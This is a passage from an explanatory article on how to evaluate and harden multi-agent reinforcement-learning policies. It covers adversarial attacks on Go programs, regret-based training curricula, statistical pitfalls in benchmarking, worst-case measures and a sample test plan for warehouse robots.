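None of the defended networks is human-robust, because an amateur could stop the ring attacks by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. The defended networks also do poorly on the search-based measure against the strongest attackers, although their results improve quickly with extra search against some of the weaker ones.

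### Does a different network help?

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe that fails on large rings. Vision transformers, a type of network developed for images, can directly combine information from any parts of the board.

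Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer for 563 GPU-days. It learned only from its own self-play, so it couldn't have inherited the weakness from KataGo's games. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained version of the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

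This shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so distance across the board is probably not the main difficulty. A much deeper transformer, or another design, might still do better. Attacking the transformer also took a lot of compute. Retraining the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer, on top of the 2,223 GPU-days used to train the original attacker.

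*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a mixture of the two designs. The researchers took 24 openings from games by the original attacker, each already containing a ring, and had the attacker play 30 games from each. It succeeded against a purely convolutional network in 70.44% of games and against the mixed network in 23.91%. But they didn't retrain the attacker, and KataGo had also looked safe until someone retrained the attacker against it. The results therefore show that design affects how well a network judges known rings, but they don't show whether the mixed network can resist a new attack.

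### What self-play leaves out

With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that always plays an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way has little incentive to explore odd strategies. It can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. Because its opponent makes the same error, neither tries to exploit it. This would explain why several independently developed programs share the weakness, but Tseng and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a strong Go program in another way.

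Self-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still lost most games that began with a ring. These networks were small, so the comparison with KataGo is loose. Still, a simpler explanation fits both cases: rings are rare in the training games, and the networks generalise poorly from the few they see. This would also explain KataGo's later failures, since by then KataGo had trained on rings but still misjudged slightly different ones.

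### Searching for hard levels during training

A developer can also search for failures throughout training instead of repairing a finished policy. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, runs the current policy on each and estimates the policy's regret. It stores the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer. Training draws on this buffer, favouring levels with high estimates and those it hasn't used for a while. One version trains the policy only on stored levels and uses the random ones just for evaluation. Like PAIRED, this version achieves minimax regret if training reaches equilibrium.

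ACCEL adds mutation to PLR. It makes small random changes to high-scoring levels and stores the changed levels that also score well. This resembles MADRID's search, except that the policy keeps learning, so a hard level may become easy as training continues.

Both methods were designed for single agents. With several agents, how hard a level is depends on the co-player, as Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate with this table of a learner's regret:

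| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Co-player A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **Co-player B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **Co-player C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of the levels, and C has the highest of the co-players, so a method that chooses each separately would pair them, for a regret of 0.4. The learner's worst weakness, a regret of 0.6, appears only when it meets A on level 1, and neither of these has the highest average regret. Samvelyan and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained agent's results, where the pair with the highest regret was one that separate choices would have missed.

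MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the learner from earlier in training, each with its own buffer of up to 1,000 levels. As the learner's opponent, it usually picks the copy whose buffer contains the level with the highest regret. With ten copies and the published setting, that copy gets 91% of the games and the others get 1% each. Half the time, the learner trains on a level from the chosen copy's buffer. Otherwise, MAESTRO evaluates the learner on a new random level, which may then enter the buffer. Freezing the copies matters because a regret estimate soon goes out of date if the opponent keeps changing.

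Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in laser tag and in a two-car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of methods that choose levels and opponents separately, such as PLR with self-play. The agents trained on random levels and then played each other on 13 human-designed laser-tag levels and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO's agents did best overall in both games. On four laser-tag levels and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on that level or track for the same number of updates. Choosing opponents by regret worked better than choosing them at random or by how often they beat the learner.

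These are good results against unfamiliar opponents, but those opponents were all trained to play well in general. Samvelyan and colleagues did not train opponents specifically to beat MAESTRO's agents, which is the test that KataGo's defences failed. MAESTRO's theoretical guarantee doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes that training reaches equilibrium. If it does, in a two-player zero-sum game where both sides see everything, the learner plays an equilibrium strategy on every level that training still uses. And because the learner trains only against earlier copies of itself, training could miss a strategy like the cyclic attack entirely.

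### When random levels do just as well

These methods also depend on regret estimates, which can be poor. Rutherford and colleagues trained teams of four simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding and found that neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than training on random levels.

Part of the reason is that much of the supposedly difficult training was practice at things the policy could already do. In their measurements, the policy already solved between 84% and 97% of runs on levels stored in the PLR and ACCEL buffers, depending on the version. Learnability reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, and these levels averaged 0.01 or 0.02.

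Their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), measures success directly. In the robot task, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability for training. A level's learnability for a team is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the robots, where $p_i$ is the share of runs in which robot $i$ reaches its goal. A map where two robots always arrive and the other two arrive half the time therefore scores 0.5. SFL clearly outperformed PLR, ACCEL and training on random levels, on hand-designed maps with one to ten robots and on 100 random maps with four robots.

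Part of this advantage may come from extra simulation. Rutherford and colleagues gave all methods the same number of updates in the four-robot task, but each of SFL's checks takes about 10 million simulated steps, while the 50 updates that follow take 6.6 million. But the policy doesn't learn from the steps in the checks, so they help only by improving the choice of levels.

If a developer has an archive of failures, SFL's success suggests retraining first on the positions that the policy sometimes gets right. The successful attacks on KataGo also moved from easier targets to harder ones.

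### Within a class of attack and beyond it

Retraining protected KataGo well against a particular attacker but only partly against new attackers of the same kind. Every attacker in the nine-round experiment used a ring, and they differed mainly in the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks had to learn them almost one by one.

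Training against rings did not protect KataGo from a different kind of attack either. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from the early version of the original, that got the December 2023 network to give away two stones. After the attacker captured them, a rule against repeating earlier board positions stopped KataGo from recapturing, and a group of the attacker's stones that had been effectively captured became safe. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, with 6% of KataGo's computing, but was less successful when KataGo searched more. Ring training probably did not cause the fault, because KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged such positions. After he added positions from this attack to the training data, the same attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

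Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since defending against each one takes little compute. The difficulty is finding enough different attacks. They also suggest training methods that maintain a population of strategies, and defences that keep learning while an attacker is probing them. As of December 2026, no published defence of a Go program appears to have withstood a newly trained attacker. KataGo's developer has released larger networks since May 2024, and its software now supports transformers, but there seem to be no published attacks on these versions.

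In football, a developer could measure how far retraining generalises by holding out some failures. For example, they could retrain TiZero on ten of its eleven kinds of mistake and then run a new search. If the search found fewer new examples of those ten, the retraining would have generalised within each kind. If it also found fewer examples of the eleventh, the retraining would have generalised to a kind of mistake it did not include.

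## How should the evaluation of a multi-agent system be designed?

The right test depends on the claim. Testing whether a training method produces better teams takes several training runs, because the claim covers every policy the method might produce. If the claim is that one frozen policy is ready to deploy, the tester should use the computing time to try that policy with more levels, co-players and attackers, since training more teams would reveal little about it.

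### Comparing training methods

Most published evaluations compare training methods, and many leave out information a reader needs to judge the comparison. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. A third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported different results for QMIX, the most popular method, on the same StarCraft map, even when they used the same game version and training length.

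The choice of maps can also change which method performs best. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on 14 StarCraft maps, in which QMIX had beaten VDN. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two methods did equally well and VDN learned faster. Papers in this area often use six maps, so a researcher could easily pick a favourable set after seeing the results.

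Their protocol asks for ten independent training runs per method. During training, each team plays 32 evaluation episodes every 10,000 time steps. The best policy found along the way then plays 320 episodes for its final score. Over 2 million steps there are 200 evaluations, and the highest of 200 scores is partly luck, which is why the final episodes matter. Each part of the protocol protects against a different error:

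| Practice | Guards against |
|---|---|
| Ten training runs | A lucky or unlucky random seed |
| Many episodes per policy | Chance within the games |
| 95% confidence interval | Mistaking noise for a real difference |
| Interquartile mean | A few extreme runs that dominate the average |
| Fixed set of tasks | Picking favourable tasks afterwards |
| Equal computing for tuning | Beating rivals only because they were badly tuned |

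Ten runs are not always enough. If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation σ, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for language models, measured σ at about 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain then requires 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99.

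A few runs with similar results can also mislead. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs were too few to rank the methods. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

The interquartile mean needs care when the aim is to find faults. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it discards the top and bottom quarter of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight training runs score 0.10, 0.12, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. The ordinary mean is 0.71 and the interquartile mean is 0.895. The interquartile mean describes a typical run well, but it excludes the two runs in which training failed.

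Reporting did not improve quickly. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers published between April and December 2022. The share of papers that stated their number of evaluation runs had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%, and a fifth of the new papers didn't say how they had aggregated their scores. Singh and colleagues put the share that showed a measure of spread at 33.8% in the older collection and 31% in the new one. (Since Gorsane and colleagues had found that a third of the older papers showed none, these may really be the shares without one. Either way, little had changed.)

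Audits from 2026 found similar gaps in neighbouring fields. Masters and Liu (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, checked 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. In a multi-robot test, this could hide the worst results if, for example, the simulator crashes whenever two robots overlap and the script leaves those runs out of the average. Among papers on reinforcement learning for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) found evidence of repeated training in 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agentic, multi-agent or mixed tasks.

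Weak comparisons can make methods look better than they are. In offline multi-agent learning, where agents learn only from recorded data, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) found that simple baselines beat several supposedly state-of-the-art methods in most cases.

One reason for the poor practice is the amount of computation that evaluation requires. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rigorous benchmarking will often take too much computation to carry out. Faster simulators reduce this problem for small games. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, completed 300 training runs of one method in 126 minutes on a single GPU, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older implementation.

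### Partners kept back for the test

More training runs don't help if every test partner resembles the partners from training, so the Melting Pot benchmark holds some co-players back. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates the physical part of a game, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The agents under test form the focal population, and the rest form the background population. Developers may train on the substrate however they like, but their agents encounter the background population only in the test.

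The score is the average reward of the focal players alone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) distinguishes two test modes. In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots, so the test measures whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the bots are in the majority, and a focal player has to work out their conventions and follow them. For example, a team of robots that always passes oncoming traffic on the left might do well in resident mode, where most of the traffic does the same, but cause collisions in visitor mode if the bots pass on the right.

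Teammates are no longer held out once a developer has used them to choose settings. *JaxAHT* therefore uses separate teammates for training, tuning and the final test. For most methods, its benchmark compared 140 combinations of settings using the tuning teammates, and only the best combination went on to the final test.

Scores with different partners also need a common scale. A score of 36 is excellent with a clumsy partner if the highest possible score is 40, but poor with a skilled partner if the highest possible is 200. JaxAHT divides each score by the score of an approximate best response to the same partner, which gives 0.90 and 0.18 here. It approximates the best response by training a new agent with only that partner, but agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher. The denominator was then too low, which inflated the normalised score, so JaxAHT raised the denominator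 to the best score seen with that partner.

The Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's design to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes five text-based settings in which agents could gain by cooperating, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. All 25 teams used the same language model and wrote code that controlled what it received as input and how the agent used its output. They could practise on public scenarios, but 14 held-out scenarios decided the result. Some included uncooperative background players, to test whether the agents could avoid being exploited.

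The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that their agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios, which is plausible, though the held-out ones may also have been harder. Comparing how far the baseline's score fell between the two sets would help separate these explanations. The contest used only the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current language-model agents can do.

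Testing with held-out populations is clearly better than testing with familiar partners, but the designers choose those populations in advance. The score is also an average, so a policy can fail completely with one background bot in twenty and still score well.

### Measuring the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures performance in the worst part of a distribution. If $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(N)}$ are a policy's success rates on $N$ levels, sorted from worst to best, its CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α%:

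$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}, \qquad k = \frac{\alpha}{100}\,N.$$

Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 random solvable levels and run the policy ten times on each. They then rerun it on the worst α% of levels and report only the new results. At α = 100%, which is the ordinary average, all the training methods they compared did about equally well in the single-robot task. On the worst levels, their own method was clearly better. In a maze task, most methods also did about equally well on hand-designed test levels and differed only on the worst-case measure.

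The second round of runs is essential because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on every level. In ten runs, it has a 1.3% chance of succeeding six times or fewer, so about 128 of the 10,000 levels will look this bad by chance. The worst 100 will all come from this group, and their average success rate will be about 58% in the first round but 90% in new runs.

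The second row of the table instead assumes a policy with a real weakness, which succeeds 30% of the time on 100 levels and 90% of the time on the other 9,900.

| Invented policy | True CVaR at 1% | First estimate | After re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good everywhere | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| Weak on 1% of levels | 30% | 29% | 36% |

Re-running the selected levels leaves a smaller error in the opposite direction, so the new estimate is too favourable. About nine of the selected levels are ordinary ones where the policy did badly by chance, and they displaced nine of the hard ones. The first estimate is close to the truth only because two errors cancel. More runs per level in the first round would make the selection more accurate.

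The same bias affects any archive that keeps the highest of many estimates, including the football archive with its four runs per policy. Take levels on which the reference policy and the target both score half the time and otherwise draw. If the search tries several such levels in one cell and keeps the highest estimate, the average result is:

| Levels tried in the cell | Average regret stored | True difference |
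|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0 |

A longer search would thus appear to find worse faults even if there were none. This effect can't explain everything in the football archive, because the highest estimate there was 1.75 and estimates for levels of this kind can never exceed 1. But it can inflate averages, and it makes an archive from a long search look worse than one from a short search of the same policy.

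The remedy takes little compute compared with the search. With four runs per policy, the difference between the two policies on such a level has a standard error of 0.35, and with 100 runs it is 0.07. Re-running the 200 worst levels 100 times with each policy takes 40,000 short runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies the same rule to an automated research agent, whose best result counts only after it has been reproduced with new random seeds.

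To use CVaR, the tester must be able to exclude impossible levels, which is hard when testing a team of agents. Random sampling will also usually miss very rare faults.

### Why one attacker is not enough

Whether a trained attacker succeeds depends heavily on the settings used to train it, such as the learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) measured this with attackers that slightly distort what a simulated robot observes. They trained 2,328 attackers for each robot policy, while earlier work typically trained 30 to 200.

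There were three types of attacker. The 600 SA-RL attackers learn which distorted observation to show the robot. The 1,296 PA-AD attackers learn which bad action the robot should take, then compute a distortion that leads to it. The 432 Robust SARSA attackers learn to estimate the value of the robot's actions and use the estimates to choose distortions. The table shows the reward of a two-legged walking robot under the strongest attack of each type, for three training methods. Advis is the researchers' own method.

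| Robot's training method | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would conclude that PA-ATLA was more than twice as robust as Advis, and one who used only Robust SARSA would conclude the reverse. The best settings also varied within one type of attack. Andam and colleagues picked the strongest 5% of 432 PA-AD settings for each of six training methods, and the six selections had little in common. A developer who tunes an attacker on an old policy and reuses it on a new one will therefore often overestimate the new policy's robustness.

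The ranking of policies also depends on how the tester combines results across attackers. In a comparison of five policies against 432 attackers, the policy with the best mean and median failed catastrophically against some attackers, although another policy had no such failures. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum and the CVaR, which is the average result over the worst fraction α of attackers, with a small α where failures are dangerous. The choice of α can change which policy ranks higher. On the walking robot, Advis was better than SA-Reg when α was 2% or less, and SA-Reg was better when α was larger.

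Each attacker played 1,000 episodes, which keeps noise low, but the reported score is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of those episodes. A robot that collapsed in a fifth of its episodes against some attacker could still get a good score.

These results come from single robots with falsified inputs, so they don't show how much the choice of attacker matters for a team facing unfamiliar co-players. The attacks on Go programs suggest that it matters there too, since several attackers failed against defended networks that a later one beat. A tester with less computing power can choose attack settings at random instead of searching a full grid. In one comparison, 56 random settings produced attacks nearly as strong as the grid's best, but never stronger.

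### Disturbances that a team must withstand and recover from

Besides problems with co-players, a deployed team can face failing sensors, slipping motors and lost radio links. In a study of 82,620 experiments, Li and colleagues distinguish two qualities that a team then needs. Robustness is how well it performs during the disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. To measure resilience, they started a new episode from the state the disturbance had produced and let the team continue undisturbed. A resilience test is thus a test on an unusual level that arose in a realistic way.

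Li and colleagues trained 3,060 teams across 18 tasks, with 34 combinations of settings per task and five random seeds per combination. They evaluated each team in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience.

Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to withstand mild ones, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Ordinary performance is therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle large faults, though it is a reasonable guide for small ones.

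Robustness also transferred poorly between kinds of disturbance. Teams that coped with one type of observation noise often coped with another, but this was a much weaker guide to how they would cope with disturbed actions or a changed environment. Robustness also transferred poorly between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Li and colleagues call these results uncorrelated, but their tests show only that the correlations were lower. That is still reason to test observations, actions and the environment separately, and to disturb both single agents and the whole team.

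The training method MADDPG, which adds noise to its actions throughout training, performed better under disturbed actions, while MAPPO and a related method performed better under disturbed observations. Choosing the best settings for each task raised average robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%.

Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they then reported, which may have inflated these gains. They provide better evidence by training new teams with a separate method, ERNIE, using the settings they had already chosen. Robustness rose by 65.8%, so the benefit of tuning appears to be real. Their environment test has a similar selection problem because it reports the worst of 50 runs with different physical conditions, such as the robots' mass, and chance may explain that result as much as the conditions do.

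### A test plan for warehouse robots

*JaxAHT* gives robots from different manufacturers sharing a warehouse as an example of teamwork between agents that have not worked together before. Suppose a company has trained six robots to carry shelves to packing stations, and they will share the aisles with two robots from another maker. The trained policy is frozen, and the company wants to know whether it can deploy the robots.

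The design of an evaluation should start with the claim being tested, because the other choices depend on it. The company might claim that a collision or a standstill of more than a minute occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ten-minute periods of normal operation. It might also claim that there is no realistic starting position from which its robots fail much more often than another competent team would. Random sampling can test the first claim, and a directed search can look for counterexamples to the second.

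Each scenario specifies the robots' positions, the open orders, battery levels and blocked aisles. The company samples starting states from warehouse records for the random test, and uses the same records as starting points for the search, which can make small changes to them. It tests faulty sensors separately, first on one robot and then on all six. It also starts some runs from the states that such faults leave behind.

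The company collects 20 controllers, none of them used in training, to run the other maker's robots. Some follow hand-written rules, some were trained with a different learning method, and some imitate recordings of human operators. The company uses ten in the search and the other ten in the final random test. Most runs pair six company robots with two of the other make, but some pair two with six, in case the warehouse later buys more of the other make.

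The company fixes the budget before it sees any results:

| Stage | What it consists of | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 10,000 levels, four runs each with the target and a reference team | 80,000 |
| Fresh re-runs | The 200 worst levels, 100 runs each with both teams | 40,000 |
| Attack | 180 trained attackers, 200 runs each | 36,000 |
| Random test | 10,000 sampled periods, one run each | 10,000 |

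If a simulated run takes five seconds, the total comes to about 230 processor-hours, not counting the training of the attackers.

The random test counts every collision or long standstill as a failure, whoever caused it. In the search, a failure counts only if it was avoidable. To check this, a reference team takes the place of the company's robots on the same level with the same partners. The reference team uses a conventional planner with only the information that the company's robots have. The search looks for levels where the company's robots fail more often than the reference team, and keeps the worst level for each combination of aisle and type of partner.

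Re-running the levels found by the search removes those where the target did worse only by luck. Suppose that on each of two levels, the target failed all four search runs and the reference failed none. In 100 new runs per team on the first level, the target fails 6 times and the reference 5, so the company drops that level. On the second, the target fails 71 times and the reference 3, which is a real fault. The company could require the target to fail at least 20 more times than the reference. If the two teams are equally good on a level, luck will produce such a gap less than once in 300 levels, even at a failure rate of 50%, where the counts vary most.

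Next, the company trains attackers against this particular policy. They control the other maker's two robots and must still make their own deliveries, so they can't simply park across an aisle. Three training methods, each with 20 settings and three seeds per setting, give 180 attackers. The company reports the policy's result against the most damaging attacker and its average result against the nine most damaging, both from new runs. If the company then retrains the policy on any failure, it needs to run a new search, train new attackers and use partners that the policy has not yet been run with.

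Suppose all this turns up nothing. In the random test, up to four failures in 10,000 runs would still support the claimed rate of less than 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But this holds only for periods like those in the records and for the ten partners in the test. Even if those ten were a random sample of all possible controllers and none caused trouble, as many as a quarter of all controllers could still cause it, at the same confidence level. To widen the claim, the company needs to test more partners rather than do more runs with the same ten.

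The results from the search and the attackers don't provide such a percentage. They show only that these methods, with this budget and this reference team, found no avoidable failure. To make that result more informative, the company could build ten altered versions of the policy, each with a known flaw, such as ignoring robots that approach from the left at one junction, and run the same search on all of them. If the search finds only three of the ten flaws, a clean result for the real policy is weak evidence that it is free of such flaws. If it finds all ten, a clean result gives the company good reason to believe that similar flaws are absent, though a flaw that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.
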